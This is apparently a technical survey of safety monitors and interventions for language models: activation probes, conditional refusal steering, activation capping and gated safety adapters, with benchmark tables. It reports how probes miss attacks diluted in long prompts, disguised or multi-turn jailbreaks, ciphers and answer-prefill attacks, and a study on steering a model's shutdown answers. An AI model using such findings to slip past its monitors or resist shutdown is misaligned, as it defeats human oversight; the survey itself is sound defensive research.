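Suppose a probe steps in when the average score of a text's tokens is above zero. A harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 40 tokens, the average is (100 − 20)/40 = 2, so the probe steps in. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, so the probe misses the passage.

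A moving average gives most weight to recent tokens. With a weight of one half, each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. The text's score is the highest value the average reaches, so the length of the surrounding text no longer matters. In the example, the average stays at −1 until the harmful passage begins, then rises to 2, 3.5 and 4.25 over the next three tokens.

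An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has one vector, q, that sets a token's weight and another, v, that sets its score:

text score = Σ e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation vector of token j after it has passed through a small neural network. Real probes sum several such "heads", each with its own q and v. Suppose q·y_j is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the harmful passage gets 75% of the total weight. In a text of a million tokens it gets 0.3%, so the passage is diluted again in very long inputs.

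MultiMax, a design from Google DeepMind, drops the attention weights, takes the highest token score for each head, and adds these scores together. Other tokens cannot dilute the maximum, but a long harmless text is much more likely to contain one token that happens to score high. As a compromise, a rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Text far from a harmful passage then cannot dilute its score, and the neighbours of one odd token can offset it.

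### The Gemini study

The fullest test of these designs is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for a probe to detect because they closely resemble ordinary security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming.

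The training data had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The researchers tested the probe on several kinds of text that differed from this data. Security experts selected and labelled short attacks, along with harmless questions that sound like attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. Other tests used synthetic conversations that began innocently, some of which became malicious. The researchers made long harmless prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, by surrounding ordinary coding requests with whole software repositories. They made long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

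They chose each threshold on separate data to minimise a weighted error, in which a wrongly flagged ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a wrongly flagged security question. The table gives percentages for some of the classifiers, and its last column shows this weighted error.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
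|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

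The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, and the attention probe missed most of them. The moving average caught them, but it also flagged one in seven long harmless prompts and three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it multiplied the cost of training by 22, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory. Rolling windows did almost as well with training on short prompts alone.

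AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers kept both used something like MultiMax. Switching from the averaging probe to the best design reduced the error over 13 times as much as training a typical probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best one.

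Language models remained slightly more accurate. According to the paper's text, one probe beat all of them, but in its results table both Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) did better than every probe. The margins are small and the error bars are wide. The difference in cost is much clearer, since the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe and Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade uses the probe's verdict when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the request to Flash when the score falls in between. The best setting sent about 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, though an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. That setting had a lower measured error than the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost was also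 more accurate than Flash. The confidence intervals overlap for most of the settings, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

The new designs helped much less with other changes in the input. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, and Flash missed 13.5%. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each short attack and checked that the model's answer was still harmful. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of these, and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

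### Reading the prompt or the reply

The Gemini probes read only what the user sends. Such a probe can act before the model writes anything, and it makes one decision per request. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural probe of this kind on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. It ran in under a millisecond, while a typical reply took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful examples caught, was 83.5% on the AEGIS 2.0 data set, against 77.3% for LlamaGuard3, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak it reached 99.1%, but Khatri and colleagues used only the part of that data set without jailbreaks, so the score is little evidence of how well the probe detects the disguised requests that a second safety layer most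 needs to catch.

Some later designs change where the probe reads the model's activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction after the user's message, on a temporary copy of the model's stored computations, and reads the activations there. The program then discards the copy so that the instruction doesn't affect the conversation. *ForeSight* (2026) reads the activations at the first token of the reply and predicts from them whether the finished reply will be harmful. Its probe therefore has to learn to flag innocent-looking requests that lead to harmful answers, and to ignore harmful requests that the model is about to refuse.

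A probe applied to the reply can evaluate what the model actually writes. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one that scores every token from activations the model has already computed, so it needs no second pass over the text. However, the probe must score unfinished replies, and some harmful text may reach the user before the probe flags it.

There are several ways to turn a stream of scores into one alarm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which reads text rather than activations, raises an alarm if one token's score passes a high threshold or two in a row pass a lower one, and the alarm then stays on for the rest of the reply. A harmful procedure that follows an opening refusal therefore still counts, and so does one that ends in a disclaimer. *TRACE* (2026) instead gives each token a small risk, q, and accumulates it:

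total risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_t)

The total can never fall, so small errors add up. If the probe gave every token of a harmless 300-token reply a risk of 1%, the total would reach 95%. To keep it under 5%, the average risk per token would have to stay below about 0.017%. The training labels apply to whole replies, so the point where the total crosses the threshold does not show where the harmful part began.

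Technical vocabulary causes a different kind of false alarm. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens often flag harmless questions containing sensitive biological terms. Their probe averages the scores in each run of 16 tokens, and in training it judges a text by the mean of its eight highest-scoring runs. A separate penalty discourages isolated spikes in harmless text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to earlier streaming probes. In another comparison, probes that read the separate outputs of the attention or feed-forward parts did better than probes that read the running vector to which the model adds those outputs. He and colleagues tested mostly static attacks, and the probe still did worse in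 long, legitimate conversations between experts.

Guan and colleagues measured how early different monitors give a warning. Qwen3Guard and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in the table are separate language models that read the text.

| Monitor | Harmful replies detected | Typical position of first alarm | Harmless replies with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average | 90.8% | 29.1% of the way through | 8.1% |
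| Probe, last token | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Probe, attention | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Probe, rolling windows | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

Rolling windows again did best among the probes. Qwen3Guard caught more, and sooner, but raised over three times as many false alarms. The researchers did not mark where the harmful part of a reply began, so it is unclear whether an alarm 14% of the way through came before it.

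### What activations add to the text

One argument for probes is that a model's activations might reveal things that its text does not. In principle, a monitor with the full text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could work out anything the activations contain, because a fixed model computes its activations from the text. The practical question is how much a probe gains from using activations that the model has already computed.

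*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that read activations from the original conversation with monitors that read activations from a replay of it. The replays kept the same words in a different format, added a system prompt or paraphrased the user's message. The monitors had to detect whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. Across four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, the original activations always gave the best result, but they beat the best replay by at most 0.014 in AUROC. The difference was larger on conversations where paraphrasing the input would have changed the model's behaviour. These monitors were adapters that could read the whole conversation, so a simple probe might benefit more or less from the original activations.

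The stronger argument for probes at present is that they need little additional computation. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, Qwen3Guard judged finished replies slightly better than the best probe (an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.982), but it needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling-window probe. Probes lose this advantage if the activations come from a second model that has to read the text again.

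A probe's accuracy also depends on whether its model can read the text. He et al. gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful text in five simple ciphers that it could not read, and the probe did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885 without retraining.

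## What can be done to the activations once a probe fires?

When a probe's score is high, a program can stop the reply or pass the exchange to a second classifier. It can also alter the model's activations while the model keeps generating, so that the model itself refuses or gives a safer answer. The usual method is to add a steering vector, and most of the research is about when and how strongly to apply it.

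### Computing a refusal direction

To find a direction for refusal, a developer runs the model on prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers, and records the activations at the last token of each prompt. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean activation on refused prompts − mean activation on answered prompts

For an activation h and a chosen strength λ, steering then gives

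new activation = h + λr

Suppose activations had only two numbers. The refused prompts are at (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2), and the answered prompts are at (0, 3) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). The refusal direction is then (3, 0). Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2. It answers a jailbreak at (0, 3), but adding the direction with λ = 1 moves the jailbreak to (3, 3), and the model refuses. The same addition moves a harmless question from (1, −2) to (4, −2), so the model refuses that too. No other λ fixes this, because the model refuses the jailbreak only when λ is above 2/3, and any λ above 1/3 makes it refuse the harmless question.

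Steering every input toward refusal also makes real models refuse harmless requests. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on every input. The model then resisted all the jailbreaks in their test, but the share of questions it answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that steering every prompt raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 12.0% to 86.0%.

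### Checking a condition first

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CAST, which adds the refusal vector only if the prompt passes a test. The test uses a second vector that represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests. At a chosen layer, the program computes the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the activation and this second vector, with a small non-linear adjustment. If the result is on the chosen side of a threshold, the program adds the refusal vector for the rest of the reply. A search over the training examples picks the layer, the threshold and the side. For Hermes 2 Pro, the program added the refusal vector when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. Both vectors are computed by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of examples varies most,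 rather than by a difference of means.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. For Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 0% to 2.2%. For Hermes 2 Pro, these rates rose from 19.3% to 83.3% and from 1.0% to 2.4%, respectively. Developers can also combine conditions into rules, such as one that makes a health assistant refuse anything not about health.

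This was an easy test for the gate. The harmful prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions from a different collection, so the two groups probably differed in style as well as harmfulness. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested CAST against seven kinds of jailbreak in *AdaSteer*. With CAST, Qwen2.5-7B blocked 42.0% of the jailbreaks, barely more than the 41.4% it blocked without it. Gemma-2-9B blocked 34.1% with CAST and 30.3% without it. In their view, CAST's gate separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, but jailbreaks imitate harmless prompts.

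### Varying the strength

Zhao and colleagues' own method, AdaSteer, has no on/off switch. It takes two measurements of each prompt and uses them to set the strengths of two pushes:

new activation = h + λ_r × refusal vector + λ_c × compliance vector

The strength of the refusal push, λ_r, depends on the prompt's position along the refusal direction. The further a jailbreak lies from refusal, the larger λ_r has to be. The strength of the compliance push, λ_c, depends on the prompt's position along a line from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmless prompts that it answered. The more harmless the prompt looks on this line, the larger λ_c becomes. Each strength is a linear function of the corresponding position, fitted to examples for which the researchers had found the strength that worked. As the paper defines it, the compliance vector is a multiple of the refusal vector at any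 one layer, so the two pushes act along the same line and partly cancel on harmless prompts.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show why the method needs both directions. Successful GCG attacks, which append a computed string to a request, had an average position of −26 along the refusal direction, and harmless XSTest questions averaged −41. Those positions gave both groups the same λ_r, 0.08. Their average positions along the second direction, −17 for the attacks and +18 for the harmless questions, gave λ_c values of 0.01 and 0.32.

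With AdaSteer, Qwen2.5-7B blocked 91.7% of the jailbreaks, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered fell from 95.0% to 91.1%. Gemma-2-9B blocked 85.9%, and the share of these harmless requests it answered rose from 86.3% to 92.8%. Without the compliance push, Llama-3.1-8B blocked almost as many jailbreaks, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%. The researchers tuned AdaSteer on a small set of jailbreaks separate from the test prompts, and all seven attacks were existing ones, not designed to get around it.

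### Leaving harmless activations alone

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix, Δ, which calculates a different push for each activation:

new activation = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues fit the matrix Δ so that Δh is close to zero for a large sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They meet the first condition by restricting Δ to the null space of the harmless activations, the directions in which those activations have no component. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so in practice they use the directions in which the harmless sample varies least.

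In the two-number example, suppose all the harmless activations in the sample are multiples of (1, −2). A suitable matrix turns any activation (a, b) into a push of (2a + b, 0). The harmless question at (1, −2) gets no push, and the jailbreak at (0, 3) gets the full (3, 0). But a harmless question unlike those in the sample, at (1, 1), also gets a push of (3, 0), and the model refuses it. A harmful request disguised so that its activation is (1, −2) gets no push. AlphaSteer has no explicit threshold, but its matrix acts as a gate, and like a gate with a threshold, its accuracy depends on how well the training sample represents real prompts.

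The table gives Sheng and colleagues' results, in percent. The jailbreaks are seven existing attacks, the harmless questions are from XSTest, and the mathematics problems are from GSM8K.

| Steering | Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreaks blocked | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless questions answered | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B: jailbreaks blocked | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless questions answered | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics |
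|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |

Constant steering damaged Llama and Qwen in different ways. Llama stopped answering sensitive-sounding questions but could still do much of the mathematics. Qwen still answered most of those questions but got almost every mathematics problem wrong, so a test of wrongful refusals alone would have missed most of the harm to it.

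AlphaSteer's weakest result on Llama was against requests written in cipher, blocking 63% of them. Sheng and colleagues say its effect on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown.

### A floor under one direction

Activation capping limits how far a model's activations can move along a chosen direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks whether a model is behaving as its usual assistant character. To find it, they had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average in normal use. Some conversations moved models away from the assistant end without a jailbreak attempt, especially those with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. The further a model had moved, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next turn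 (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52).

Capping sets a minimum, τ, for the activation's position along this direction, v:

new activation = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the activation's position along v is 2, the program adds 3v to bring the position up to 5. It leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. One direction therefore determines both whether to intervene and how strongly, with no separate probe.

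Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied the floor at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the floor, these jailbreaks had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the models in the study, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. They chose the layers and the floor by comparing settings on these same tests, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

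The floor was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so the method must adjust many harmless replies a little. The benchmark scores suggest that these small adjustments do little damage. However, the method is aimed at changes of persona, and the study gives no figures for computed strings or ciphers.

### Acting during the reply

CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer rely mainly on activations from the prompt. An attacker who can supply the first words of the model's answer might get past them, because the model then appears to have already agreed to help. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (June 2026), Mitra reported that steering failed against this attack, but a probe on the first few tokens of the reply still detected the harm. Mitra attributed the probe's success to its reading a direction almost at right angles to the refusal vector.

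Those findings no longer count as evidence, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported, including the failure of steering and the success of the probe. The explanation was weak anyway, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are also almost at right angles.

Mitra stands by the theoretical part of the paper, which did not depend on the experiments. The argument there is that a gate that decides whether to act by comparing activations at one layer with a harmless reference cannot catch an attack whose activations match that reference, even if it checks every token. This is close to true by definition, and it does not show that supplying the start of an answer produces such activations. A probe on the reply would also miss an attack that kept the probe's score low.

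SingProbe-Med, a system in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, can intervene while a medical model with 100 billion parameters is writing a reply. It monitors the model for errors such as wrong doses or drugs that are unsafe for a particular patient. Four probe signals estimate whether the text so far makes a medically important claim, whether the reply as a whole is heading towards harm, whether an error is likely in the next 32 tokens, and whether an error has just become identifiable. The system intervenes only if the first signal is high and either the overall harm score is also high, or that score is moderate and one of the two timing signals is high.

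The intervention changes the scores of candidate tokens instead of the activations. The developers trained a LoRA adapter on medical errors, which gives them a copy of the model that prefers mistakes. For the 100 tokens that the original model ranks highest, the program calculates

new score = (1 + α) × original model's score − α × error-trained copy's score

Suppose α is 3, and the original model gives a wrong dose a score of 4.2 and the right dose 4.0. The error-trained copy gives them 5.0 and 3.0. The wrong dose then scores 4 × 4.2 − 3 × 5.0 = 1.8, and the right one scores 4 × 4.0 − 3 × 3.0 = 7.0. This adjustment ends after at most 64 tokens, and the model then continues normally.

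With the 64-token window, 11.7% of erroneous answers became safe and 12.6% became uncertain, while 2.5% of safe answers got worse. Leaving the intervention on until the signals subsided made only slightly more erroneous answers safe (12.6%). The window mainly saved time. Running both copies throughout raised the average time per request from 37.3 to 60.9 seconds, while the developers estimate 39.2 seconds with the window.

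### Where the errors go

A gate reduces the number of harmless replies that steering spoils, roughly in proportion to how rarely it opens on harmless text. If constant steering spoils 86% of harmless replies and the gate opens on 1% of them, gated steering spoils about 0.9%. The gate also reduces protection proportionally. If it opens on only 70% of attacks, the model has only its own refusals to stop the other 30%. The overall result therefore depends on the gate's errors, and is better only if the gate is accurate on the text it receives in use.

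In SingProbe-Med, constant intervention lowered the medical model's score on competition mathematics from 66.7 to 60.0, and on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult general requests, from 52.1 to 46.2. With the gate, the intervention never started on either test and the scores did not change. On medical questions, the gate caught 51.7% of harmful replies at a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, and 12.0% at a threshold set for 1%. In the correction test, 2.5% of all safe answers got worse, as did 9.3% of the safe answers on which the gate opened. These figures imply that the gate opened on about 27% of safe answers, so the test must have used a looser threshold. The same calculation gives about 83% for erroneous answers.

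Results for CAST vary so much that they reflect how researchers set up the gate as much as the method itself. Sheng and colleagues found that three models with CAST solved none of the mathematics problems, which they attribute to the gate classifying mathematics as malicious. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of the original (50% means no change), their CAST version of Gemma-2-9B scored 24.7%, while Zhao and colleagues' version scored 50.3%, although the two papers share three authors. Sheng and colleagues' circuit-breaker version of Llama-3.1 also fell from 81% to 48% in mathematics, whereas Simko and colleagues found no such loss in the published Llama-3 version. Sheng and colleagues' comparisons may therefore understate how well rival methods perform.

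*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports the best published result for a gate. With gated steering, the model refused 12.0% of harmless prompts, the same rate as without steering. But those prompts came from the same distribution as the detector's training data, where a gate should do best. On Mistral, the gate also did not improve resistance to role-play jailbreaks.

Errors can occur even when the gate makes the correct decision. The same paper describes cases in which CAST's gate opened on a harmful request, but the push made the model produce repetitive text instead of a refusal. The automated judge counted this text as compliance, so the measured attack success rate against CAST was close to 100%, although the replies were useless to an attacker.

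A program can also check the effect of a push before accepting it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions about whether a process should accept being shut down. If a classifier detected the topic and the model favored the answer that refused shutdown, the program tried five strengths of push and used the smallest that changed the answer without making other tokens much more likely. The classifier raised eight false alarms on the final test, and none of them changed an answer. But the procedure changed the model's choice in only two of 96 shutdown scenarios, and in both cases only when the options were in one particular order.

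### When steering weakens safety

Developers also use steering vectors for purposes unrelated to refusal, such as changing a model's tone or character, and these vectors can make harmful answers more likely. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple jailbreaks raised it to 80%.

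*Steering Externalities* (2026) traces the effect to two changes. Steering makes refusals less likely in the first few tokens of a reply, where refusal training has much of its effect. It also moves the activations of harmful requests towards the region that harmless requests normally occupy. The second change could affect other add-ons, since a probe or gate trained on the unsteered model would then receive activations unlike those it was trained on.

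*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses training to find the direction within a steering vector that makes a model less safe, then removes that direction while keeping the vector's intended effect. According to the paper, earlier work found that the vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts how much safety the model loses, but that removing this overlap does not fully restore the model's safety.

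## How do safety adapters work, and do they survive ordinary fine-tuning?

A fixed steering vector shifts every activation the same way, while a LoRA adapter's shift depends on the input, so training can make its effect strong on some requests and weak on others. But an adapter that is always on also changes the answers to harmless requests, so several recent designs control when it acts.

### The size of an adapter

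For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r) × BA

A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. The rank, r, is the number of rows in A and the number of columns in B. The constant α sets the scale of the update.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 (0.78%) of the original. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up 33.6 megabytes and the adapter takes up 0.26 megabytes. The program multiplies the input by A, which gives 16 numbers, and then multiplies those by B, without ever computing BA, so the extra computation is also about 1/128 of the original.

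Suppose the rank is 1, A is the row (1, 2), B is the column (3, −1) and α/r is 1. For an input of (2, 1), A gives 2 + 2 = 4, and multiplying B by 4 gives (12, −4), which the adapter adds to the layer's output. For an input of (2, −1), A gives zero, so the adapter adds nothing. An adapter of rank 1 is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, and an adapter of rank 16 combines 16 of them.

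In *CLEAR* (2026), training a rank-8 safety adapter on two matrices per layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct adjusted 3.4 million parameters instead of 8 billion and used 34 gigabytes of memory instead of 92. Training time fell less sharply, from 5 hours 8 minutes to 3 hours 18 minutes. Developers can also replace such an adapter with a newer one without redistributing the whole model.

### Adapters that run beside the model

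In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) describe an adapter that is a small network running alongside the base model. It reads the base model's activations without changing them. They use it both to classify text and to make replies safer.

When used as a classifier, the adapter is a more elaborate kind of probe. The most accurate version is a smaller copy of the large model, with vectors one-sixteenth as long. It takes in the large model's activations at every layer. The table gives AUROC for detecting harmful requests and for detecting summaries that contain false statements.

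| Classifier | Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | False summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | False summaries, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Adapter | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Separate full-size model | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The adapter adds less than 1% to the model's computation, while a separate full-size model doubles it. For harmful requests, the adapter beats a linear probe by only 0.03 to 0.04, which may not justify the extra engineering. It beats the probe by much more for false summaries, at least on Mistral.

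To make replies safer, a second adapter produces its own scores for the next token, and the program mixes them with the base model's:

new scores = λ × base model's scores + (1 − λ) × adapter's scores

Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a score of 4 and "Sorry" a score of 2, while the adapter gives "Sure" a 1 and "Sorry" a 5. With λ = 1, the program ignores the adapter and "Sure" leads. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 2.5 and 3.5, so "Sorry" leads. The classifier reads the prompt and sets λ to 1 if the prompt seems safe, a method Krishna and colleagues call targeted alignment. Otherwise the program uses a lower value, which was zero in the results below.

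The tests used Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. One adapter was a shrunken copy of the model, and the other duplicated the model's last two layers and fine-tuned the duplicates. The StrongREJECT column shows the average harmfulness of replies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the JailbreakBench column shows the percentage of safe replies.

| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
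|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA adapter, always on | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Duplicated layers, targeted | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Shrunken copy, targeted | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |

Applying the adapter selectively preserved most of the ability that the always-on adapter lost. The shrunken copy's scores may overstate its safety, because StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless replies as well as safe ones, and the quality of this adapter's text fell quickly as the base model's share of the mixture shrank. The design depends heavily on the classifier, because Zephyr rarely refuses on its own.

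### One risk score for each prompt

CLEAR puts the gate inside the adapted matrix multiplication. For an input h, the output is

h′ = (W + gΔW)h = Wh + g × ΔWh

where g is a score between 0 and 1. If the adapter's full contribution is (12, −4), a score of 0.5 reduces it to (6, −2). At zero the contribution disappears and the output is Wh, exactly what the frozen model would compute. The score changes from prompt to prompt, so a developer cannot merge a gated adapter into W in advance. It has to remain a separable module.

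The program first runs the prompt with the adapter off. A small neural network, the gate, reads the activations at three layers and produces g, which stays the same for the whole reply. The gate learns from about 262,000 harmless and harmful prompts, including harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks, while the adapter learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. An extra loss pushes the scores of harmful prompts above those of harmless ones by a set margin. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters answered 3.25% of harmful requests when trained without this loss and the extra weight on disguised prompts, and none when trained with both.

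The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The harmful requests are from HarmBench and the harmless ones from XSTest.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Adapter, always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
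| Adapter with gate | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |

The gate saved most of the mathematics score but none of the knowledge score. One possible cause is that the gate ends in a sigmoid, which never reaches exactly zero, so even a harmless prompt receives a little of the update.

These were plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, so the 0.5% is weak evidence about disguised ones. *CLEAR* reports that the rerouted Llama-3, which uses always-on adapters, answered 15.5% of HarmBench requests, whereas Zou and colleagues measured 1.2% for plain requests in the rerouting study. Because of this mismatch, only figures from the same paper can be safely compared here.

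In another test on Gemma, an attacker altered the activations directly. The attack succeeded 0% to 18.4% of the time against the gated version, depending on the layer, and 31% to 54% of the time against the always-on adapter. But the gated version also had a step that pulled unusual activations back towards those of harmless prompts, so the gate may not be the reason the attack succeeded less often.

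A wrong score affects the entire reply. If a harmful prompt scores near zero, the adapter stays almost inactive however the answer develops. The opposite error appeared on Gemma, where refusals of harmless requests doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%. The gate was also less accurate on small models, with an AUROC of 0.78 on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.96 on a 7-billion-parameter one.

### A decision at every token

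In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) designed a gate for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text. They argue that the risk often becomes clear only as the reply develops, because a model may refuse a harmful request on its own or drift into a harmful answer to an ambiguous one. Their gate therefore uses a linear probe on the last layer to check the activations before the model generates each token.

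If the probe's estimate of risk exceeds 0.8, the program turns the adapter fully on for the next eight tokens. For example, if this happens while the program is computing token 40, that token is unchanged and the adapter acts on tokens 41 to 48. Another estimate above 0.8 during those eight tokens restarts the count. Otherwise, g returns to zero and the program computes the following tokens with only the frozen model's weights, although the text written with the adapter on still influences them because it remains in the conversation.

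To train the adapter to redirect harmful replies partway through, Ma and colleagues cut such replies just before the first clearly risky token and added a sentence such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe continuation. The adapter learned to write these additions, and the probe learned to recognise the cutting point. Choosing that point is partly a matter of judgement because harmful content can emerge gradually.

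The table compares the gated adapter with the same adapter always on. Each figure is an average over either five safety tests or three general-ability tests, and higher is better.

| Model | Safety: original | Safety: gated | Safety: always on | Ability: original | Ability: gated | Ability: always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 57.2 |
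| Qwen3.5-2B | 86.5 | 87.7 | 84.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | 83.5 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 54.8 |

The gate prevented most of the loss of ability, but the gains in safety were small, at 0.7 to 2.3 points. Some individual test scores changed more than the averages. On the 2-billion-parameter model, one test of ability rose by 9 points and another fell by nearly 5. The researchers chose the threshold based partly on the same tests, and small changes to it affected the results. On a mixture of five tests, a threshold of 0.8 raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average by 1.46 points, while 0.7 lowered it by 0.45.

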